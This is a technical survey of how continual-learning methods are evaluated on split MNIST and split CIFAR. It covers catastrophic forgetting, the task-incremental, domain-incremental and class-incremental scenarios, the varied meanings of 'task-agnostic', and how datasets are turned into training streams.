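# Evaluating continual learning without task labels on split MNIST and split CIFAR

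## Continual learning and the split image benchmarks

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on data that arrive in stages and change from one stage to the next. The model should learn the new material without forgetting the old. People do this routinely (someone who takes up the violin can still play the piano), but artificial neural networks mostly cannot. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the old and new data, even though this takes a lot of computation.

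Researchers usually study the problem on small image datasets. They split a dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-100 into groups of classes, train one network on the groups in sequence, and test it on all of them at the end. Each group is a *task*, and an image's *task label* identifies the task it belongs to. An evaluation is *task-agnostic* if it withholds the task label from the model during training, at test time, or both.

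### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose we train a small network with ten outputs, one for each digit, on images of handwritten 0s and 1s until it tells them apart almost without error. We then train it only on 2s and 3s, and it soon separates those just as well. After this second stage, it classifies images of 0s as 2s or 3s.

The way the network is trained makes this outcome hard to avoid. For each picture, the network computes ten raw scores, $z_0$ to $z_9$, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_o = e^{z_o} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ of the correct digit. The derivative of that loss with respect to a score $z_o$ is $p_o - 1$ for the correct digit and $p_o$ for every other digit, and gradient descent moves each score against its derivative. So every picture of a 2 or a 3 lowers the scores for 0 and 1, and nothing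 in the second stage raises them again. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) saw the same effect on a larger scale in *iCaRL*. They trained a network on a hundred kinds of object, ten at a time, with no protection against forgetting, and by the end it predicted only classes from the last ten.

Low scores for the old digits account for only part of the forgetting. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) gave each pair of digits its own output layer and computed the loss only for the pair in training, so learning 2 and 3 did not change the output weights for 0 and 1. The pairs shared two hidden layers of 256 units each. Accuracy on 0 versus 1 still fell substantially after the network learned 2 and 3, because the shared layers had changed. After the network had trained on all ten digits, its accuracy on each of the first two pairs was back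 at chance (50%).

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the general explanation that training on a new task changes weights that mattered for the old one, because the training objective covers only the new task. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks if their images arrive mixed together. The network is therefore large enough for both, and some settings of its weights serve both tasks, but training on one task after the other fails to stay near those settings.

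In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that learning a new task would cause only mild forgetting, since the many small weight changes might largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Three years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the sums with 1 (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and the reverse) and then on the sums with 2. After a single round of training on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones properly. They called the interference "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than anything seen in people. Roger Ratcliff reported similar failures in 1990, and in 2013 two groups, led by Rupesh Srivastava and Ian Goodfellow, found the same problem in the deep networks that were then becoming popular.

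### The datasets and the usual splits

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and American high school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or about 6,000 and 1,000 per digit.

The two CIFAR datasets contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made them by labelling part of the larger 80 million tiny images dataset. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Its classes are also grouped into twenty "superclasses" of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm,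 pine and willow.

Researchers turn one of these datasets into a continual learning problem by dividing its classes equally among tasks. In split MNIST the tasks are usually 0/1, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9, though some authors shuffle the digits before pairing them. The common divisions give the following numbers.

| Benchmark | Tasks × classes per task | Training images per task | Test images per task | Chance accuracy within a known task | Chance accuracy over all classes |
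|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 × 2 | about 12,000 | about 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 × 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 × 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 × 5 | 2,500 | 500 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |

The two right-hand columns differ because a model given the task label only has to choose among the classes in that task. In the twenty-task version of CIFAR-100, the label alone cuts the candidates from a hundred to five.

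Permuted MNIST, an older benchmark, includes all ten digits in every task, but each task scrambles the pixels of its images in its own fixed random order. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, consider this unrealistically easy, because a scrambled digit looks unlike any image from earlier tasks, whereas in split MNIST a 7 in a new task can look much like a 1 from an earlier one. Researchers still use permuted MNIST despite this criticism. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it, together with a version that rotates the digits, to replicate the 2016 work of the same title by Kirkpatrick and colleagues.

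### Where the splits came from

Split MNIST began with an experiment by Zenke and colleagues in which each pair of digits had its own output layer. They chose this design to avoid what they called crosstalk between digits at the output, which is the downward push on old scores described above. The usual term for such a layer is an *output head*, and a network with one head per task is *multi-head*. A multi-head network needs the task label at test time to select the right head.

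A *single-head* network has one final layer shared by all tasks. For example, a network that has learned all five pairs might be given a picture of a 0 and produce scores of 4 for the digit 0, 1 for the digit 1, 6 for the digit 2 and less than 4 for every other digit. It answers correctly if the test restricts it to 0 and 1, as in the multi-head version, but answers 2 if it must choose among all ten digits, as in the single-head version. Farquhar and Gal therefore argued that the multi-head version can make a method appear to have solved a problem when it has not, and they recommended single-head split MNIST as the simplest adequate test.

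In another version, a single head has just two outputs, which every pair of digits reuses, so the question might be whether a digit is even or odd. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) includes this version in its survey of set-ups. The three arrangements are called task-incremental learning (the model is told the task at test time), class-incremental learning (the model chooses among all ten digits) and domain-incremental learning (all tasks share the same two answers).

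CIFAR-100 came into continual learning through work on classifiers that can keep adding classes. In a 2017 computer vision conference paper, Rebuffi and colleagues sought a classifier that could, at any point, choose among all the classes it had seen so far. They found no agreed way to test this, so they proposed putting the classes in a fixed random order, training on them in batches, and testing after each batch on every class seen up to then. For CIFAR-100 they used batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes. Because the classifier predicts without a task label, their paper is a more direct precursor of today's task-agnostic tests than the original split MNIST is.

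Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, took the incremental CIFAR-100 of Rebuffi and colleagues, fixed it at twenty tasks of five classes, and gave the network a separate classifier for each task, which reintroduced the task label. A year later Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, used twenty tasks of five randomly drawn classes under the name "Split CIFAR" and credited the benchmark to Zenke and colleagues, whose main CIFAR experiment had instead used all of CIFAR-10 as the first task, followed by five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. The "Split CIFAR-100" that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) used in *Three types of incremental learning* had ten tasks of ten classes. Because the name does not fully specify the stream, a reader comparing two results on split CIFAR has to look up the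 number of tasks, the number of classes in each, and the kind of output head.

These benchmarks spread largely because they take little computation and are easy to set up. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues ran split MNIST on a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for 2,000 training steps per task, a workload small enough that they could repeat every experiment twenty times with different random seeds. Rebuffi and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 runs with ten different class orders and gave the dataset's manageable size as the reason. The benchmarks also need no new data and keep the original datasets' standard division into training and test images, so another laboratory can rebuild the same stream from little more than a list of the classes in each task.

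The splits also give the experimenter considerable control. The images keep the same size and style throughout, the classes are equal or nearly equal in size, and each change of task happens at an exact point. Van de Ven and colleagues say task-based streams are attractive because this control lets researchers study one aspect of continual learning in isolation, but they add that sharp boundaries between tasks are a poor model of much real-world change. Farquhar and Gal worried that researchers would be tempted to make an evaluation look more serious by moving to harder images. Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-100 does not change whether the set-up gives the model the task label.

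### The methods under test

Nearly every comparison on these benchmarks includes the same few methods, which differ mainly in what they carry over from one task to the next.

Parameter regularization adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that were important to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC; Kirkpatrick and colleagues) estimates each weight's importance at the end of a task, using the Fisher information. Synaptic intelligence (SI; Zenke and colleagues) instead tracks how much each weight contributes to lowering the loss during training.

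Distillation protects a network's outputs while letting its weights change. In *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF, 2016), Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem record the old network's outputs on the new task's images, then train the network to keep producing those outputs while it learns the new labels. The method stores no images from earlier tasks.

Replay methods store earlier examples or generate substitutes for them. In experience replay (ER), the network trains on current examples together with a few from a limited store, the *replay buffer*. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) presents this as a very simple baseline that works with a very small store. A-GEM, the method of Chaudhry and colleagues, checks before each training step whether the step would raise the average loss on a sample of its stored examples. If so, it corrects the direction of the step.

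A template classifier chooses a class without using the network's output scores. The best-known example is iCaRL, from Rebuffi and colleagues, which averages the network's internal features over the stored examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. iCaRL also uses replay and distillation during training, so it belongs to several families of methods.

### Two reference scores

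The main result of a run is normally the final average accuracy, which is the mean test accuracy over all tasks after the stream ends. This number is hard to interpret on its own, so most comparisons include two reference scores beside it.

The lower reference score comes from plain sequential training, in which the same network learns each task in turn with an ordinary loss and no protection against forgetting. Papers label it "none", "finetuning" or "baseline". A method that scores no better gains nothing from its added mechanisms. The upper reference score comes from joint training, sometimes called "offline", in which the network trains on the data of all tasks at once. In their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues gave joint training the same total number of steps as the sequential runs, 10,000 for split MNIST, and drew every batch from all five tasks.

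Both scores depend on the training recipe and the network, so neither is a mathematical limit. Hsu and colleagues ran plain sequential training with three optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, and listed each result as a separate baseline. They concluded that Adam, the optimizer most papers used, was generally a poor choice for this kind of training. A method compared only with a network trained by Adam may therefore owe part of its lead to a weak baseline.

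## What "task-agnostic" means: which task information is withheld, and when

Two recent papers split CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five classes. In *CARES* (2026), the model receives the task label at test time, so it only has to choose among five classes. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026), it receives no task label at test time and has to choose among all hundred classes by the end of the stream. The two papers' accuracies are therefore not comparable.

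### Four kinds of access

The task label at test time is one of four things an experimenter can give a model or withhold. Another is the task label during training, which identifies the task each batch comes from. According to *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), a method can use these labels to organize its memory or adjust the model's behavior.

A method may instead be told only when the data change during training, which gives it the task boundaries. EWC needs at least this much, as Hsu and colleagues point out, because it has to run its end-of-task calculation before the next task begins. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats labels and boundaries as distinct forms of privileged information, since a label can guide what a system does and a boundary can signal when to consolidate what it has learned. Labels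 always reveal the boundaries, because the label changes at each one. Boundaries reveal the labels only on simple streams, such as those where each task appears once and a method can number the tasks by counting boundaries. If the first task comes back later, the boundary shows only that something has changed.

The remaining item is the set of answers the model must choose from, which can vary even when the task label stays hidden. Kirichenko, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Task-agnostic Continual Learning with Hybrid Probabilistic Models*, scored the same trained models twice, once with only the answers that all tasks share as options (two for split MNIST) and once with every combination of task and answer (ten). "All classes" can also mean every class in the stream or only those seen so far, though these are the same once the stream has ended.

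The table shows how the common settings combine these four kinds of access.

| Setting | Task labels in training | Task boundaries in training | Task label at test time | Permitted answers for a split MNIST image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | usually | usually | yes | the two digits of its task |
| Domain-incremental | varies | varies | no | two answers shared by all tasks |
| Class-incremental | usually | usually | no | all ten digits |
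| Task-free | no | no | normally no | two shared answers, or all ten digits |

*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) notes that a task label at test time does not help if the model never had labels in training. A label such as "Task 2" would not correspond to anything the model had learned.

### The three scenarios, worked through for a picture of a 2

Van de Ven and colleagues define the three scenarios by the function that the model has to learn. Each example has an image $x$ from the set $\mathcal{X}$, a task $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ (they call a task a "context"), and a label $y$ from the set $\mathcal{Y}$. The label gives the position of the class within its task. Split MNIST has five tasks and two positions, "first" and "second". A picture of a 2 has $c = 2$ and $y$ = "first", because 2 is the first digit of the second pair.

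In task-incremental learning the function is

$$f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}.$$

The model receives the image and the task number, so it only has to choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3. Outputting "first" is equivalent to outputting "2", because the task number determines which digit is first.

In domain-incremental learning the function is

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}.$$

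The model gets only the picture and has to decide whether it shows the first or the second digit of its pair. With the usual pairs, every first digit is even and every second digit is odd, so the model only has to tell even digits from odd ones. If it mistakes a 2 for an 8, its answer is still correct because both are even. If an experimenter shuffles the digits before pairing them, the two answers stand for arbitrary groups of five digits. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, there are ten shared answers, each covering ten classes that may have nothing in common. Van de Ven and colleagues concede that split datasets are usually less intuitive or realistic in this scenario. Their supplement has a more natural example, in which a model learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks, and is tested on whether an animal is a mammal or a bird.

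In class-incremental learning the function is

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}.$$

The model again gets only the picture, but now it has to identify both the task and the position within that task. Five tasks with two positions each make ten combinations, one for each digit, so the model has to choose among all ten digits. Most networks output the digit without naming a task, but an answer of "2" still places the image in the second task.

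Nine of the ten possible answers are wrong for this picture of a 2. The 3 belongs to the same task as the 2, and the other eight belong to other tasks. Task-incremental testing removes those eight before the model answers. The even-or-odd version doesn't penalize confusing the 2 with a 0, 4, 6 or 8. Only class-incremental testing penalizes all nine mistakes. The eight across tasks are especially hard to avoid because, without replay, the model never trains on 2s together with digits from other tasks, such as 1s.

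These scenarios describe the test, whereas "multi-head" and "single-head" describe the network. The two descriptions often coincide, but a network reported as single-head may still use task labels at test time. In one experiment on ten permuted MNIST tasks, van de Ven and colleagues gave all tasks one head and used the label to switch off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each task. With plain sequential training, this network reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a multi-head network that also had the label.

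### The scenarios leave training open

None of the three formulas covers what task information the model gets during training. According to Van de Ven and colleagues, a scenario specifies whether task labels are available in testing, but not necessarily in training. In their main experiments, the methods had the labels throughout training. EWC and iCaRL, for instance, made an extra pass over each task's images after training on that task, which requires a signal that the task has ended. A class-incremental score can therefore come from a method that was given every task boundary during training.

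The 2025 overview *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* reports that the vast majority of task-incremental and class-incremental algorithms assume hard boundaries between tasks. These algorithms use the boundaries to divide training into phases and to decide what to preserve from earlier tasks.

Some researchers treat knowledge of the task boundaries as part of the scenarios. Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2023), in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, write that all three scenarios provide the boundaries during training. An early preprint of the framework, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), did assume clearly separated tasks, but the 2022 paper dropped that restriction. Lässig and colleagues themselves ran the domain-incremental and class-incremental versions of split MNIST with no task information in training or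 testing, so the scenario and the task information given during training can vary separately.

In supervised class-incremental training, the class labels often reveal the task. On split MNIST, for example, an image labelled 2 can come only from the pair 2/3. Domain-incremental labels are less informative, because an image labelled "even" could come from any of the five pairs. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore call it good practice in the domain-incremental scenario to state whether the model has task labels or boundaries in training.

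Other classifications also cover training. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) distinguishes "learning labels", which a method has only in training, from "permanent labels", which it also has at test time. *Supermasks in Superposition* uses a three-letter code. The first letter is G if the method is given the task in training and N if it is not, the second letter does the same for test time, and the third is s if the tasks share answers and u if they do not. Class-incremental learning is GNu. The paper lists only GG, GNs, GNu and NNs, which leaves out the class-incremental runs of Lässig and colleagues, which would be NNu. The code also treats task identity as a single item, so it cannot describe a method that is given the task boundaries but not the labels.

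### One word, several protocols

Researchers use "task-agnostic" for several of these combinations. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, use it for training in which the task boundaries are unknown or do not exist. They trained networks on ten permuted MNIST tasks without indicating when the task changed, then on a version in which each task blended gradually into the next. They contrast both with a "task-aware" experiment, in which the competing methods were given the task boundaries.

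Kirichenko and colleagues also use "task-agnostic" to describe training. Their method, HCL, must infer the current task from the data in "task-agnostic" runs, while in "task-aware" runs it receives the task label during training. Neither kind of run provides task labels at test time, and the tasks share the same output classes, so both are domain-incremental.

In *TAME*, Zhu, Majzoubi and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition, under which the model must not be given the task identity in training or at test time. They object to calling an earlier method, iTAML, task-agnostic, because it needs task labels in training. Their results table avoids the ambiguity by grouping methods according to whether they are given the task identity in both phases, in training only, or in neither.

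By contrast, Sokar, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *Self-Attention Meta-Learner for Continual Learning*, withhold the task label only at test time. Their method adds a branch with its own output layer for each new task and trains that branch on the task's images. At test time it joins the outputs of all the branches and chooses the class with the highest score. They call this "task agnostic inference". Kirichenko and colleagues use the term "task-aware" for the runs in which HCL likewise has labels in training but not at test time, although the two protocols differ in the set of possible answers.

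*LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 19 continual learning methods, also uses the test-time meaning. In its configuration file, `setting: task-agnostic` selects class-incremental learning and `setting: task-aware` selects task-incremental learning. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) likewise uses "task agnostic" as another name for class-incremental learning, and specifies that the system has task labels during training. A reader who expects *TAME*'s stricter meaning will think these results come from a harder protocol than they do.

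In work on language models, *CRAFT* (2026) uses "task-agnostic inference" for a method that first infers the task and then loads the components for it. The method infers the task by averaging predictions over the first several prompts of a test task, so the prompts arrive grouped by task. A model classifying single images in random order would not have this information.

"Task-free" is used a little more consistently. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines online task-free learning as training without task boundaries or identities and testing without task identities. Lässig and colleagues and the Bayesian overview use "task-free" in much the same way. "Online" adds a separate condition, which in *LargeMonitor* means that the model sees each example exactly once. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that neither "online" nor "task-free" implies the other.

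Another exception is the "task-free" version of split MNIST that van de Ven and colleagues built in their supplement, in which each pair of digits fades into the next and the first pair returns at the end. They called it task-free because the stream has no sharp boundaries. They ran it in all three scenarios, and the model still had task labels during training in the task-incremental and class-incremental runs. Only the domain-incremental runs were task-free in the sense used in the table above.

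Neither term is enough to identify a protocol, so a plain description is better. For example, *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) states that the test covers all classes observed so far and that the model does not get the task identity at test time. This specifies the test conditions, but readers still have to check the training procedure for what task information the model gets during training.

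### Farquhar and Gal's five requirements

A clear description of a protocol does not make it a good test. Farquhar and Gal proposed five requirements for one, and asked researchers either to meet them or to say openly which ones they had set aside:

- A. Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the model sometimes confidently mistakes a new image for an old class.
- B. All tasks share one output head.
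- C. The model has no task label at test time.
- D. The model cannot retrain freely on old tasks.
- E. There are more than two tasks.

They illustrate the list with a Mars rover that meets new kinds of terrain. The rover controls the same motors everywhere, which is the reason for a shared head. If it could reliably tell rock from dust, it could use a separate controller for each and might not need continual learning at all. Their main argument against test-time labels is that anyone who has the label can usually train a separate classifier for each task, and this would generally work better.

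Requirements B and C are easy to confuse, so Farquhar and Gal tested a variant that meets one and violates the other. They trained a network with a single ten-way head as usual, but at test time they masked every output except the two for the correct task before taking the most probable class. All the methods succeeded, including regularization methods that had classified only the most recent digits correctly without the mask. Using the task label at test time was enough to hide those methods' failure, even with a shared head.

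Their experiments give less support to some of the other requirements. When they violated D by looping through the tasks several times, the regularization methods still did badly, and they acknowledge that ignoring D might not bias a comparison. The evidence for E is stronger. Over the first two tasks of split MNIST, a regularization method with a few stored images looked as good as a method that replayed generated images, and the gap between them appeared only later in the stream.

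Single-head split MNIST meets all five requirements, but a method can pass this test even if it is given every task boundary during training. Farquhar and Gal put "unclear task demarcation" on a second list of optional, harder conditions, and observed that researchers generally assume the boundaries are known during training.

The rover is also an imperfect match for their recommended test. Its motor commands mean the same thing on rock and on dust, so its problem is domain-incremental, whereas each new task in single-head split MNIST adds new classes. The example supports hiding the task label, but it does not show that a model should have to choose among the classes of all tasks.

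### The case for giving the label

Van de Ven and colleagues disagree that the field should abandon task labels at test time. In some real problems the task is always clear. Someone who learns several musical instruments knows which one they are playing, and still benefits if practice on one helps with another. A system that always knows the task can avoid all forgetting by keeping a separate network for each one. They therefore argue that the research problem is to improve on separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common, saving computation, or using one task to improve performance on another.

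Both sides thus accept that separate classifiers are a strong solution once the label is available. Farquhar and Gal conclude that a test with labels misses the point of continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that such tests have used too weak a baseline, usually plain sequential training of one shared network. They propose instead a baseline that divides the available parameters among the tasks and trains a smaller, separate network on each. In their own task-incremental experiments, most methods beat plain sequential training but fell short of this baseline.

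Their argument shows that task-incremental learning is a real problem, but the split image benchmarks are not its best example. *Continuum* (2021), a paper on a software library for building continual learning experiments, says that a task label at test time is necessary only when the algorithm needs context to know which task to solve. Suppose one task asks whether a digit is even and another asks whether it is greater than 4. The correct answer for a picture of a 2 is "yes" in the first task and "no" in the second, and nothing in the picture shows which question applies. In the usual split MNIST, each digit belongs to exactly one task, so this conflict never arises and the label only reduces the number of possible answers.

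Without the label, a method that uses separate networks must select which one handles each image. This selection is a function from images to tasks, $\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C}$, and van de Ven and colleagues point out that learning this function one task at a time is itself a class-incremental problem.

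## How a dataset becomes a stream

Two experimenters can withhold the same task information from their models and still train them on very different data. To turn MNIST or CIFAR-100 into a stream, an experimenter assigns the classes to tasks, puts the tasks in order, shuffles the images within each task, cuts them into mini-batches (the small sets of images used for each weight update) and decides how many passes the model makes over them. Researchers fix some of these choices and randomize others.

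### From classes to mini-batches

Split MNIST usually pairs the digits in numerical order, so every run begins with 0 and 1. Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović (2021), in *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning*, drew a new random partition of the classes for each of their 20 runs. Van de Ven and colleagues also regrouped the classes for every random seed, on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. In these experiments, the number and size of the tasks stayed fixed, and the classes in each task were chosen at random.

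A random partition usually sets the order of the tasks too, because the first group drawn becomes the first task. An experimenter can also fix the groups and randomize only their order. Shanahan and colleagues did this for a twenty-task CIFAR-100 stream in which each task was one of the dataset's twenty superclasses, so the five kinds of tree always arrived together. In *CLIMB*, Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort (2026) drew the five classes of each task at random, which usually scatters the trees over several tasks. They gave every method the same sequence of classes for a given seed, because the grouping and order can change the score.

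Tasks can differ in size. Lefebvre and colleagues also ran an irregular version of the twenty-task stream, with 1 to 12 classes per task and 100 in total. They used 20 seeds for it instead of the usual five because the random task sizes add variation. Some streams start with one very large task. One published set-up, whose results Li and colleagues reproduced in their software library, had a first task of 50 CIFAR-100 classes, followed by five tasks of ten. Shanahan and colleagues included streams that present one class at a time, so the model learns its first class without any other to compare it with.

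The experimenter then shuffles the images within each task. If the images were left sorted by class, a ten-class task would become ten one-class tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues draw every mini-batch of a task independently from the same distribution, so the data don't change systematically until the next task begins.

Shuffling does not guarantee that every mini-batch contains every class. With CIFAR-100 mini-batches of 256 images, a class is very unlikely to be missing in a task of ten classes. With mini-batches of 10, a common size in online experiments, the chance that a given class is absent is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The model then updates its weights on some classes without seeing the others, which is the same problem that causes forgetting between tasks, on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues use the term "intra-task forgetting" for the loss of what a model learned from earlier mini-batches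 of the same task.

### Offline and online training

In offline continual learning, the model has all the training data of the current task at once and can go through it many times. In online continual learning, the data arrive in small mini-batches and the model makes a single pass. (A score labelled "offline" may also refer to joint training.)

The experiments of van de Ven and colleagues are offline. For split MNIST, they trained for 2,000 steps per task with mini-batches of 128, which gives 256,000 draws from about 12,000 images, or roughly 21 passes. For split CIFAR-100, they trained for 5,000 steps per task with mini-batches of 256, which gives 256 passes over each task's 5,000 images. The online setting of Li and colleagues uses one pass and mini-batches of 10, which gives 500 steps for a CIFAR-100 task of the same size.

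The single pass limits how well a model learns a task in the first place. *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) reports accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks of 81.8% after 20 passes and 61.0% after one, using the same replay method. The model had no earlier tasks to forget, so forgetting cannot explain the gap of about 21 points. A low final score on an online stream may therefore reflect poor initial learning as well as forgetting.

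"One pass" over the data has no single definition. In their online experiments, Shanahan and colleagues drew each mini-batch at random from the current task's images and drew no more images in total than the training set contains. They acknowledge that the model probably saw some images more than once. On split MNIST, they made 12,000 draws per task from about 12,000 images. If the draws were independent, about 37% of the images never appeared.

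Lefebvre and colleagues made only one pass over the incoming data but used each mini-batch for three weight updates. They also added 128 images from memory to every 10 from the stream. Their models learn from images without class labels. The training is online in the sense that images outside the memory are unavailable once their mini-batch has passed, though each image can contribute to several updates. Determining how much training a model received therefore requires the number of updates and the amount of replay as well as the number of passes.

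### A general formula for streams

So far every stream has switched abruptly from one task to the next. Van de Ven and colleagues give a formula that also covers gradual changes and tasks that return. They separate the set of tasks, which they call contexts, from the stream that draws on them. The stream is a sequence of "experiences" $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, each a set of images that the model can use freely until the next one arrives. Image $i$ of experience $t$ follows the distribution

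$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p_c^{t,i}\, \mathcal{D}_c,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the data distribution of context $c$ and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that the image comes from that context. In other words, the experimenter first picks a context at random, using these probabilities, and then draws an image from it. The set of contexts determines what can change in the data, and the probabilities determine how it changes over time.

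The ordinary split is a special case in which one context has probability 1. In this split, an experience is the entire training set of a task, so the model can go over it repeatedly. In a single-pass stream, an experience is one mini-batch. The formula also extends to continuous changes, such as a gradual rotation of the images, where an integral over angles replaces the sum.

For their task-free version of split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues used 10,000 experiences of 128 images each. The probability of each context rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, stays at 1 for another 1,000, and falls back to 0 over the next 1,000. To find where context $c$ is in this cycle at step $t$, they compute

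$$x_c^t = \bigl(t - (500 + 2000(c-2))\bigr) \bmod 10{,}000$$

and then set the probability to

$$p_c^{t,i} = \begin{cases} x_c^t/1000 & \text{if } 0 < x_c^t \le 1000 \\ 1 & \text{if } 1000 < x_c^t \le 2000 \\ (3000 - x_c^t)/1000 & \text{if } 2000 < x_c^t \le 3000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The "mod" operation keeps the remainder after division by 10,000, which makes the schedule circular, so the first context returns at the end. The following table shows the calculation for three steps. Contexts 3 and 4 have probability 0 at all three.

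| Step $t$ | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 5 | Expected images in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $x$ = 2,000, $p$ = 1 | $x$ = 0, $p$ = 0 | $x$ = 4,000, $p$ = 0 | 128 from context 1 |
| 1,000 | $x$ = 2,500, $p$ = 0.5 | $x$ = 500, $p$ = 0.5 | $x$ = 4,500, $p$ = 0 | 64 from context 1, 64 from context 2 |
| 9,000 | $x$ = 500, $p$ = 0.5 | $x$ = 8,500, $p$ = 0 | $x$ = 2,500, $p$ = 0.5 | 64 from context 5, 64 from context 1 |

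At step 9,000, context 1 has an unreduced value of $9{,}000 + 1{,}500 = 10{,}500$, which the mod operation turns into 500. If the first pair is 0/1 and the last is 8/9, the batches now contain 0s and 1s again, mixed about equally with 8s and 9s. From step 9,500 onwards they contain only 0s and 1s. The figure of 64 images per context is an average, because the generator picks a context separately for each image. A typical batch at one of these midpoints has about 53 to 75 images from each context.

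Over the whole stream, each context supplies the equivalent of 2,000 full batches, the same as in the group's ordinary split MNIST. The gradual version changes when the images arrive, but not how many come from each pair. It also still passes over the data many times, drawing 1.28 million images from a set of 60,000, so this task-free stream is not online.

Images of 0 and 1, the first pair, disappear at step 1,500 and come back after step 8,500, which gives the model 1,500 steps to relearn them before the stream ends. Its accuracy on that pair in a final test is therefore a poor measure of how well it remembered the digits during the 7,000 steps without them. The second pair is a better test of memory because it disappears at step 3,500 and never returns.

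### The Gaussian schedule

Shanahan and colleagues let individual classes fade in and out, without grouping them into tasks. For MNIST they divide 1,000 mini-batches into 200 "micro-tasks" of five mini-batches each. The images in each micro-task come from a randomly chosen set of classes. A class's chance of belonging to the set follows a bell curve over training, with a maximum of 1 and a width of 50 mini-batches. The peaks of the ten classes are evenly spaced, in random order.

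With ten peaks spread over 1,000 mini-batches, neighbouring peaks are about 100 mini-batches apart, or two widths. When one class is at its peak, each neighbour's curve is at about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. Halfway between two peaks, both curves are at about 0.61. At most points in the stream, the data therefore come mainly from one or two classes, and the dominant class keeps changing.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same procedure to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. If the curves keep their width of 50 mini-batches, the peaks are only 10 mini-batches apart and about a dozen classes are likely to be present at a time. The stream is then much more thoroughly mixed than the one for MNIST.

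Their own method, which trains an ensemble of simple classifiers on the features of a frozen, pretrained network, did worse on the gradual streams. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy over all ten classes was 79.0% with five sharp tasks, 78.3% with one class at a time and 50.1% with the Gaussian schedule. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 55.3% with twenty tasks to 39.0%. This may be because the method relies on seeing roughly equal amounts of each class, which randomly chosen micro-tasks do not guarantee. The CIFAR-10 results also varied more from run to run under the Gaussian schedule, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points compared with 0.4 for the five-task split.

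### Blurred tasks and returning classes

A blurred stream keeps the division into tasks but lets some classes appear in several of them. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) describes an early version, which keeps 90% of the images in each split CIFAR-10 task and swaps the other 10% with other tasks. This mixing did not prevent severe forgetting. With 1,000 training images per task and a replay buffer of 500 randomly selected images, the model ended with 0% accuracy on the first task and 78.8% on the last.

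*Rainbow Memory* (2021) describes a similar design called "Blurry-M". Each task draws $(100 - M)$% of its images from its own major classes and $M$% from the remaining minor classes. With $M = 10$, a task of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has 9,000 from its two major classes and 1,000 from the other eight. The first task therefore contains all ten classes, and later tasks introduce no new ones.

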